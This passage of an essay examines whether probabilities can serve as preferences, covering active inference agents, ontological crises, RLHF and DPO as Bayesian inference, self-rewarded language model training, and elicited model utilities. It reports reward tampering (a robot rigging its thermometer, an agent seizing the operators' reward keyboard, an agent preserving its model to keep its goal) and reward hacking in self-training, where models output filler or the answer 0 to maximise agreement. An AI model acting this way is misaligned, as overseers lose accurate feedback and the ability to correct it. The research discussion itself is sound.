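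*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends goals of this kind as the natural way to avoid wireheading. It accepts that they need an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. That is true, but many ordinary mistakes lead to unexpected observations, which the agent can learn from. A mistake that makes the hut seem warm produces exactly the readings the robot expects from a warm hut, so the robot has no reason to check again.

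### How the sensor limits the preferences

Champion and colleagues show that preferences over hidden states can conflict with preferences over observations if a designer specifies both. Their target distribution uses the model's own probabilities for observations in each state, so the preferences over states determine how often each observation should occur.

Suppose a worn thermometer reads warm with probability 0.8 when the hut is warm and 0.3 when it is cold. If the target gives a warm hut probability c, it must give a warm reading the probability

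0.8c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.5c.

Since c lies between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0.3 and 0.8. A target of 0.6 for a warm reading corresponds to a target of 0.6 for a warm hut. A target of 0.9 would require c = 1.2, which would make the probability of a cold hut −0.2. Rescaling can't fix this, because only one value of c solves the equation. In Champion and colleagues' example, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the target is 0.8, so the two states would need probabilities of 2 and −1.

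With more states and readings, the permitted preferences are all the weighted averages of the distributions over readings that the individual states produce. The range is narrower when the readings carry less information about the state. If the thermometer read warm half the time whatever the temperature, the only permitted preference would be a 0.5 probability of a warm reading. Any preference would be permitted if each state always produced its own distinct reading.

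The limit applies only when the target has to cover states and observations together. A program that uses preferences over readings alone can run with a target of 0.9. But heating the hut can't make an unaltered thermometer read warm more than 80% of the time. A matching robot can reach 0.9 exactly only by changing the thermometer, so a target outside the permitted range gives it a reason to tamper with it.

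Staying within the range removes that reason for a robot that minimises risk alone, but not for one that minimises expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Suppose the target for a warm reading is 0.7. Keeping the hut warm 80% of the time produces exactly that frequency, so the risk is zero, but the worn thermometer is noisy, which adds 0.52 nats of ambiguity. A thermometer stuck on warm has a risk of 0.36 nats and no ambiguity, so the robot prefers it. The ambiguity penalty is supposed to lead agents towards informative observations, but here it makes the robot choose a sensor that gives no information about the hut.

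Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer, since every distribution over states is valid. However, only two of active inference's four standard ways of writing expected free energy follow from defining it by the risk over states, although that definition has a justification. All four follow if it is defined by the risk over observations, but nobody has yet justified that definition from first principles. Champion and colleagues also ask whether preferences that an agent learns by counting would stay within the limit. If every reading it counts comes through the same unaltered thermometer, the long-run share of warm readings must lie between 0.3 and 0.8, so the learned preferences should end up in that range even if the starting counts were outside it.

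### When the model changes

Hidden states are part of a model, and learning can change the model. The robot might discover that its single state "fire" covers both a clean fire and a smouldering one that fills the hut with fumes. It then has to divide its old preference for a fire between the two. Two states can also merge. If the robot wanted one of them and not the other, it now both wants and doesn't want the combined state. Or the new model may have no state that corresponds to what the robot wanted.

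When an agent changes its ontology, the set of things that exist according to its model, its goals may refer to things that the new model doesn't include. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. Defining goals over sensory inputs avoids the crisis, since the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because designers care about the world and an agent may manipulate its inputs.

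De Blanc proposes translating between the models. For each state of the new model, the translation gives a probability for each state of the old one, and a second translation goes the other way. A program adjusts both so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, using KL divergences to measure the errors. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells, so the agent still wanted only to stand at the right end.

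This was an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If it had wanted the second cell from the left, which looks the same as the third, the same translation would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell 0.503. A preference distribution has to go through the translation in the other direction. If all its probability was on the old second cell, the new distribution gives 0.72 to the second cell, 0.27 to the middle one and about 0.01 to the left end. A maximiser with the translated utilities would stand in the second cell. A matching agent with the translated distribution would aim to spend about a quarter of its time in the middle, even though the original preference was only for the second cell. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

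### What the variables refer to

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, describes a more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than observe, such as the happiness of strangers. They want the strangers to be happy, and believing it isn't enough. But the inputs to these values are variables in the person's own model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish.

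This makes it hard to help the person. A helper that uses the person's model may make wrong predictions, but a better model may not include the things the person cares about. In Wentworth's example, the helper is an AI, and asking for the person's opinion doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where nobody reported them. The AI may conclude that the person prefers that massacres go unreported.

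Some variables do refer to something. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern people call a tree, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like. To make this idea precise, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different hidden variables. In both models, the hidden variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so once its value is known, one observation gives no further information about another. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's model looks like.

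They prove that this is guaranteed exactly when each observation alone is enough to work out the first agent's variable. The condition is necessary because the second agent might use the first observation as its hidden variable, so the first agent's variable has to be recoverable from that observation alone, and the same goes for every other observation. Their example is a gas at equilibrium. Each chunk has the same temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal nothing about a distant one. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

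De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal if its programmers defined temperature as what all parts of the region have in common. The quantum model would have to make nearly the same predictions about those parts as the old model, but it wouldn't have to include atoms. This definition also makes a goal harder to fake. If the hut has a thermometer in each corner, putting a candle under one makes its reading differ from the others. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a stranger's happiness or a ghost's, because neither shows up in every observation.

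### Whether to keep the goal inside the model

If a goal refers to the model's variables, storing the goal and the model together, so that any revision covers both, prevents some errors. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* discusses a proposal by Bill Hibbard to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about hidden states. A model that assigns 90% probability to the first of two states might record this as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A separate reward function that rewards a high first number would now encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. If each preference were stored with its state, relabelling the states would move the preferences too.

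Sharing the sensor's probabilities helps in a similar way. If the robot's target for a warm hut is 0.9, the worn thermometer implies a target of 0.75 for a warm reading. If the robot then learns that the thermometer has deteriorated, and that the probability of a warm reading is now 0.6 in a warm hut and 0.4 in a cold one, the target for a warm reading falls to 0.58 while the target for a warm hut stays at 0.9. A separately stored target of 0.75 for the reading would now be outside the permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6.

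Learning could wrongly update the goal as if it were a belief. Suppose the robot stores its preference for a fire as counts of 7 for "fire" and 1 for "no fire", which gives a probability of 0.875. If it updates these counts like any others, 24 days without a fire lower the probability to 7/32, or about 0.22, so a long cold spell weakens the robot's preference for a fire.

A learned model can also leave out the thing a goal is about, because representing that thing doesn't help with prediction. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) explains that neural networks trained to reconstruct images pixel by pixel may ignore small but important features and use much of their capacity on irrelevant ones, such as the exact texture of a wall. If the flame in the hut's stove takes up only a few pixels, the learned model may have no state for it.

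An agent that foresees such changes may try to prevent them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent with belief-based rewards can have a reason to preserve its predictive model, because a future version with a different model might pursue something else. The agent could instead ensure that its reward function changes to match the model. Designers can remove the incentive by having the agent plan as if its current model will choose all its future actions. If the goal and the model are a single object and the agent can't update one without the other, it can protect its goal only by not learning.

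Forecasts and preferences can therefore usefully share variables, but it is harmful for them to share an update rule. Evidence about thermometers should change which readings the robot aims for, and evidence about fires should change which states it distinguishes, but a run of cold days shouldn't change how much it wants to be warm. To treat these cases differently, the robot has to keep track of which numbers are forecasts and which are preferences, even if it stores them together.

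Some discoveries should change what an agent wants, as when someone stops believing in ghosts. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* argues that people often revise their picture of the world and have views about how to adapt their values when they do. An AI should learn the ways of adapting that people would endorse on reflection. This seems a better standard than similarity between models, but Bayes' rule doesn't provide it, because the rule determines only how confident someone should be that there are no ghosts, not what they should care about instead.

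### The options in practice

Researchers who use deep active inference, in which neural networks learn the generative model, have to settle these questions for agents that see images. Mazzaglia and colleagues survey the main options. Under each option, the preferences can diverge from what the designer cares about in a different way.

| Preferences over | What the designer supplies | What is left ungrounded |
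|---|---|---|
| Observations | Images or readings of the desired situation | Whether the world is as it appears |
| Latent (learned hidden) states | A trained model and the preferred states in it | Whether those states match anything in the world, and whether they keep their meaning after retraining |
| A reward signal, treated as an observation | A reward function | Whether the reward measures success at the task |

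Preferences over observations are the easiest to specify, because a snapshot of the desired situation is enough. Researchers have rarely used them in deep active inference because images are hard to match. A photograph of a warm hut at noon differs in almost every pixel from one of the same hut at dusk, even if both show the desired situation.

Latent states can leave out such differences, but Mazzaglia and colleagues stress that these states need not have the same structure as the environment's real states and may differ between agents. Champion and colleagues add that a network may mix several features together in ways people can't interpret, which makes it hard to say which states are preferred. One solution, used with simulated and real robots, is to take a snapshot of the goal and have the model infer the corresponding latent state. Whenever the model changes, the designer can repeat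 this with the same snapshot to keep the preference from referring to the wrong state, though the agent may still misjudge what the snapshot shows.

Rewards avoid both difficulties, but Mazzaglia and colleagues caution that they work well only in well-engineered environments. The robot with the candle shows why, since its thermometer is in effect a reward signal.

More data about rewards may not help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent whose human operators enter its rewards on a keyboard. Its experience may fit two models equally well, one in which the reward is whatever the keyboard records and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. The paper instead proposes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any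 model it finds sufficiently plausible. This agent leaves the keyboard alone, because seizing it wouldn't satisfy the operators. But this works only if the agent already considers the second model plausible, and the rewards so far are no evidence for that model over the first.

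## Language models: reading and training on their own probabilities

A language model is a generative model of text. It takes some text, called a prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes a response by sampling one token after another. People act on these responses and computers run them as code, so the model's samples are also actions. Researchers can read the probabilities directly and change the training, which allows tests that would be impossible with an animal.

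### Predictions that act on the world

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as unusual active inference agents. Training corresponds to perception, because it adjusts the model to reduce its surprise at the text it receives, and writing corresponds to action. A model's text can change the world when someone posts it online, follows a plan in it, feeds it to other software or picks up an idea from it. Some of those changes appear in the text that developers use to train later models. Pezzulo and colleagues had argued that language models differ fundamentally from living things, which learn by acting on their surroundings. Kulveit and colleagues think this difference could mostly disappear.

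Language models lack a fast route from action back to perception. As Kulveit explained to Filan, when a person moves a hand, what they see changes immediately. But when a user follows a language model's advice, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. A model also doesn't distinguish its own output from its input, since each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

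They foresee three ways of closing the loop. A model's text could end up in the next model's training data, developers could tune new versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and people's replies. They predict that a tighter loop would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

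By late 2026, agents built on language models could use the results of their actions within a task, but those results usually didn't change the model's weights. For example, an agent can run a program, read the error message and try something else, because the message becomes part of the text it is working from. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text, as mostly finished before deployment.

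Much of this tuning also uses rewards from outside the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards for verifiably correct answers or working code as central to recent advances in reasoning. Agents trained this way aren't a test of the prediction in *Predictive Minds*, because that prediction is about models driven by prediction error alone.

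Even for such models, training on data influenced by their own outputs might not be enough. Suppose a chatbot recommends one café 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Everyone follows its advice and writes a review, and developers train the next version to predict which café a review is about. Its average surprise is lowest if it gives the cafés probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the split stays the same. This ordinary training doesn't directly reward the model for making the world more predictable, because it treats the reviews as fixed and adjusts only the forecast. Reinforcement learning would do so if the developers rewarded recommendations that led to unsurprising reviews. The chatbot could then learn to recommend the same café every time, which would reduce the average surprise from 0.67 nats to zero.

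### Preferences as a ratio of two models

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make a language model write what people want. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns from their choices to give each response a reward. The language model then learns to write responses with high rewards.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model that only maximised reward would end up producing nothing but the highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. If r(y) is the reward for response y, the tuned model π should maximise

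J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π₀).

Here β is the weight of the penalty, so it does the job that 1/β did in the earlier conversion of utilities into probabilities.

To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. When we put this into J, the terms containing π₀ cancel:

J = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*).

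Since Z doesn't depend on π, J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. The best tuned model is therefore the original model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a model answers complaints curtly with probability 0.8 and politely with probability 0.2. The reward is 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a curt one, and β is 1. The tuned model is polite with probability 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8), or 0.405, and curt with probability 0.595. Someone who read these probabilities as preferences would conclude that the model prefers to be curt, although its training rewarded only politeness.

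Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They connect this to active inference, which also treats an agent as a generative model, not just a rule for picking the best action. The formula has the same form as the one Nuijten and colleagues use to multiply a forecast by preference factors. Here the preferences come from people's comparisons, not from the model's predictions.

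The formula is exact if the model writes everything whose probability the formula changes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole trajectory. If part of the trajectory comes from the world, the problem of optimistic inference returns. Suppose a web search is equally likely to find a useful page (reward 1) or a useless one (reward 0). With β = 1, the formula raises the probability of the useful page to 0.73, but training the agent can't change the search's odds.

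Given the models before and after training, one can also work backwards to the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define a tuned model's implicit reward as

β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_ref is the reference model from which tuning started. In the example, this is 0.70 for a polite answer and −0.30 for a curt one. The difference is 1, the same as in the original rewards. The implicit reward omits β ln Z, but this is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

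Rafailov and colleagues assume that the probability of a person choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between the responses' rewards. They can therefore substitute the implicit reward for the unknown one and train the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Models of up to six billion parameters trained this way controlled sentiment, summarised texts and answered in dialogues at least as well as models trained with the standard method.

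The implicit reward depends on both the trained model and the reference model, although the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". A single model's probabilities are consistent with every possible reward function, because for any model π and any reward r, training on r would have produced exactly π if the reference model's probabilities had been proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/β).

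Rafailov and colleagues themselves give a reason not to treat probabilities as goals. They want a model to know about a misconception that half of people believe, but not to repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. The probability that correctly forecasts what people will say is therefore the wrong target for the model's own answers.

### A reward from a single model

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim to find a reward inside a single language model. They use inverse reinforcement learning, treating the people who wrote the training text as experts and each token as an action. A language model calculates a score for each possible next token, called a logit, then exponentiates and rescales the logits to get probabilities. Li and colleagues show that the logits solve a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem if we read each one as an action value,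 which is the reward for a token plus the value of what can follow.

Let Q(s, a) be the logit for token a after text s, and let V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is a positive constant. If adding token a turns s into s′, the "endogenous reward" for the token is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Over a whole response, all the V terms cancel except V(prompt), so the total reward is α times the log probability of the response, plus V(prompt). Among responses to the same prompt, the most probable one therefore always has the highest reward. This is the earlier conversion formula, and it needs the same premise as Ortega and Braun's theorem, that people prefer whatever they tend to produce. Li and colleagues accept that responses which are common in the training data will get higher rewards, but those responses include common misconceptions.

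The probabilities also leave some of the reward undetermined. If we add the same number to every logit after a given text, V rises by that number but no probability changes. Suppose a response has two tokens, with log probabilities of −0.5 and −1. V is 3 for the prompt, 2 after the first token and 0 at the end, and α is 1. All three rows of this table have the same probabilities:

| | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Total |
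|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 added to every logit after the first token | −9.5 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 10 added to every logit after the prompt | 10.5 | 1 | 11.5 |

The probabilities therefore don't determine how much each token contributes to the reward. They also don't determine whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another, because the change in the last row would add 10 to the reward for every response to one prompt without changing the probabilities. We could use a model's probabilities to rank the possible replies to a letter with good news, or those to a letter with bad news, but not to tell whether good news is better than bad. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards explain the same behaviour, so their guarantee about the reward's accuracy covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

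RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. The endogenous reward, computed from the probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did so 70.2% of the time. Three methods that asked the same model for a judgment scored between 44.2% and 64.6%, and four specially trained reward models scored between 63.8% and 70.1%. The endogenous reward did best on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), but was only slightly better than chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). Qwen's developers had already tuned the model to follow instructions and give responses people like, so the result doesn't show that learning to predict text is enough to produce such a reward.

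The endogenous reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. On pairs of academic responses, it scored the preferred one higher 76.9% of the time with instructions suited to academic work, but only 30.4% of the time with instructions suited to entertainment. A single model can therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a mathematics model using the endogenous reward from a frozen copy of itself. Its average score on five tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They also prove that such training can reduce the build-up of errors over a long response, but that repeating it brings no further improvement.

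The training adds no information about which answers are correct. By construction, the original model is already the best policy for the endogenous reward plus an entropy bonus. The theory predicts an improvement only because the training omits that bonus, which makes the model concentrate on responses that were already probable. If the reward is ln π₀(y), the formula for π* gives a best model proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then get 0.69 and 0.31 at β = 1, and 0.99 and 0.01 at β = 0.1. This helps if the more probable answer is correct and does harm if it isn't.

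### Training on confidence and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models to be confident. Their reward, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over tokens to the model's own distribution for the next token. It is zero when all tokens are equally probable and rises as the model concentrates on a few of them. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing it the answers. For comparison, they rewarded other copies for correct answers or for agreeing with the most common of the model's own answers. These are the percentages of tasks that each version completed correctly:

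| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics problems and better on code, although all the training problems were mathematical. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reward covering the whole response encourages the model to explain its reasoning in more detail.

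But the method failed when a frozen copy of the original model calculated self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the model being trained began adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the reward while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current version of the model calculated the reward. Rewarding low entropy or giving random rewards also led to collapse.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) rewarded agreement instead. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that reached the most common answer earned a reward of 1. At its best, the model's accuracy about doubled on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model rewarded for correct answers. With the third, accuracy peaked after 400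 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes their reward, because identical answers always agree.

A model that collapses in this way may still be able to solve the problems. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on agreement correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for a physics problem it had solved correctly. Both times it earned the full reward, because all its answers to each problem were 0.

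Training can strengthen a mistake. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. The majority of 7 sampled answers is wrong with probability 0.71, and the majority of 101 is wrong with probability 0.98. Each time the wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more probable. If β is 1 and each round starts from the model produced by the previous round, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of e per round. Its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over the first three rounds, and approaches 1.

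If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the probability would stop at 0.80. But Shafayat and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001, far too weak to prevent near-certainty. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

The same process can improve average accuracy. Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.6, and that answer is right on 70% of problems. On the other 30%, the right answer has a probability of 0.4. The model starts with an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If it learns to give its most probable answer every time, accuracy rises to 0.70, although it can no longer solve the remaining 30%. Training can go further and lead the model to answer 0 to every problem, even those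 where its most probable answer was right, because giving the same answer to all problems earns just as much reward.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in majority votes. A small sample can miss the model's most probable answer, and taking more samples corrects this. But if the most probable answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more certain to be wrong. Their method for learning more cautiously from close votes matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They concede, however, that it is generally impossible to tell whether the most probable answer is wrong without outside information, because a clear majority looks equally reliable either way.

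In one study, He and colleagues examined both rewards for confidence and rewards for agreement. They conclude that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell under every method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the initial model than on the details of the training. Zhao and colleagues may therefore have reported stable results because they stopped training before accuracy fell.

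However, He and colleagues also found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse and could improve reasoning even when the initial majority answers were all wrong. The calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 covers a single problem, and training on one problem can help with others even if the model learns the wrong answer to it.

Some remedies make the vote harder to manipulate. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply when three models trained on majority votes, but that a method that also used paraphrased questions was more stable. A model that answers 0 to everything would still pass a test based on paraphrases. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. They also saw sustained improvement when the reward came from checking a solution, which is often easier than finding one. Known answers and solution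 checks can both catch a confident mistake because neither depends on the probability the model assigns to an answer.

### Asking a model to choose

Researchers can also look for a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They described two outcomes at a time, A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

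They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if both variances are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time.

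This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. But when Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

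Later work confirms that forced choices are orderly but finds that they show only so much. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models on four topics. These predicted 94.4% of other choices on average, but the paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that cycles remain even when the wording and order of the options stay the same, and that random variation around a single ranking doesn't explain them. Several rankings together predict the choices better than one does.

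This and the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* could both be true. A list of 500 outcomes contains 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cycles, which might be concentrated among certain outcomes.

Language models' numerical answers are also inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. The answers broke this rule so badly that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. This matters for programs that use a language model to estimate a user's preferences, but it is weaker evidence about what the model itself would choose.

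*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even reordering the options or negating a statement can make answers less consistent. It still defends forced choices, because language models tend to avoid open questions about values.

A choice between A and B is also a text probability, since the model gives each letter a probability of coming next. But it differs from the probability of the sentence that describes the outcome, and from the model's forecast of whether the outcome will happen. "The flight is delayed" may be a more probable sentence than "every disease is cured", and a delay is certainly more likely to happen, but a model can still choose the cure every time. Ranking the 500 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues by the probability of their descriptions could therefore give a different order from asking the models to choose.

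A direct test would compare that ranking with the models' choices. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used the same model in both ways on pairs of responses from RM-Bench. On chat questions, the better response had the higher endogenous reward in 84.7% of pairs, but when asked to compare the two responses, the model picked the better one in only 55.1%. The two methods must therefore have favoured different responses in at least 29.6% of pairs.

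## Whether these are really preferences

When a language model picks one outcome over another, or a robot lights the stove because its target for warmth is 0.9, probabilities guide what the agent does. Many philosophers would deny that this makes the probabilities preferences. They think a mind needs beliefs to describe how things are and desires to move it to act, and that neither can replace the other. The debate is mostly about predictive processing, a family of theories, including active inference, which hold that the brain perceives, thinks and acts by reducing the errors in its predictions.

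### The shopper and the detective

A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas an unmet desire is a reason to change the world. The best-known illustration is in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct the list. If the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Later philosophers called this a difference in direction of fit.

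This suggests the objection that no prediction is a desire, because we should give up a prediction that turns out false but need not give up a desire that goes unfulfilled. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue similarly that predictions are not desires, since only predictions can be true or false. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* rejects their argument as resting on a misconception of what desires must be like. It identifies desires with a brain signal that predicts reward in the very near future.

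A better reply starts from Anscombe's own example. The shopper's list and the detective's record could be identical word for word, and they would still differ because people use one as an instruction and the other as a report. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum point out in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that "belief" in Bayesian statistics means any probability distribution over states. Whether such a distribution is revised to fit the world likewise depends on the system that contains it.

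Junker and colleagues then look at how active inference programs work. A standard program keeps one table of numbers for how hidden states produce observations, another for how actions change the states, and a third, C, for preferences. Suppose C encodes a preference for seeing red over blue, but the agent finds blue everywhere it goes. The agent learns to expect blue, but C doesn't change, so it still prefers red. They conclude that C has the functional characteristics of a desire. A textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes such preferences as simply beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues think such descriptions misrepresent what the equations do.

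The objection therefore fails against an agent with a separate preference distribution. It still applies to what Junker and colleagues call optimistic predictive processing, in which the agent has no table C and acts because it predicts good outcomes and does not revise that prediction. The mountain-car agent of 2009 worked this way. Junker and colleagues point out that Friston and colleagues first showed it the correct movements while it could not intervene, then let it act to make its observations match what it had learned.

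### Confidence that failure can't lower

A prediction has to resist evidence to cause action, because otherwise the agent could stop predicting instead of acting. Junker and colleagues report a dilemma that the philosopher Colin Klein raises about cases like the thirsty person who learns that the water is unsafe. If the prediction of drinking can't change, the person can't learn what is worth doing, but if Bayes' rule can change it, going thirsty for a long time will change it too.

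This could happen quickly. Suppose a traveller is 99% sure of being in a region where a thirsty person has a 90% chance of finding water each hour, and gives a 1% chance to being in one where the hourly chance is only 10%. Each hour without water divides the odds of being in the better region by nine. After three dry hours, the probability of being there has fallen from 0.99 to 0.12. The traveller should now expect to stay thirsty, but wants water more than ever.

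One could add conditions to the prediction, such as "unless the water is contaminated". Klein objects that even a simple creature would need an enormous number of conditions to cover every situation it might meet. Someone whose desires are separate from their beliefs can come to prefer bottled water without changing their beliefs about thirst.

Defenders of predictive processing usually answer that the brain gives some predictions high precision. Whether this is a real answer depends on what sets the precision. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) treats precision as an estimate of how reliable a prediction is. It borrows the term "first priors" from Allen and Tsakiris for predictions about bodily conditions that a person must maintain to stay alive. Core body temperature stays between about 36.5°C and 37.5°C, so the brain can predict it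 very reliably, and any departure automatically counts as a serious error. The high precision here comes from a record of accurate prediction, as it would for any other belief.

But this works only for things that usually go right. By the third hour without water, the traveller's prediction of finding it has failed repeatedly, so its precision, if that is an accurate estimate of reliability, should have fallen just when the traveller most needs to search. If the precision stays high or rises, something other than reliability is setting it. If need can raise it and repeated failure can't lower it, then it is a desire, even though it is called confidence.

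Kiverstein and colleagues recognise that bodily needs can't explain everything people do, since thrill-seekers risk their lives for fun. They extend first priors to habits and skills, such as drinking coffee in the morning, and argue that feelings help to set precision by registering what is good or bad for the person. This is a plausible account of motivation, but it adds an evaluation to the prediction. If precision depended on reliability alone, it would favour drinking coffee even when someone wants to give it up, because the prediction that they will drink it has almost always been right.

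The philosopher Andy Clark fairly responds, and Kiverstein and colleagues agree, that a theory that represents utility and probability separately also has to explain why some possibilities motivate us in some situations but not others. A utility function that gives water a higher value in the desert doesn't explain why the value rose. So predictive processing may explain where motivation comes from no worse than such a theory does. But someone can be sure the stock market will crash and do nothing to cause it, so the precision of a prediction still has to be separate from its probability.

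### Hoping for the unlikely

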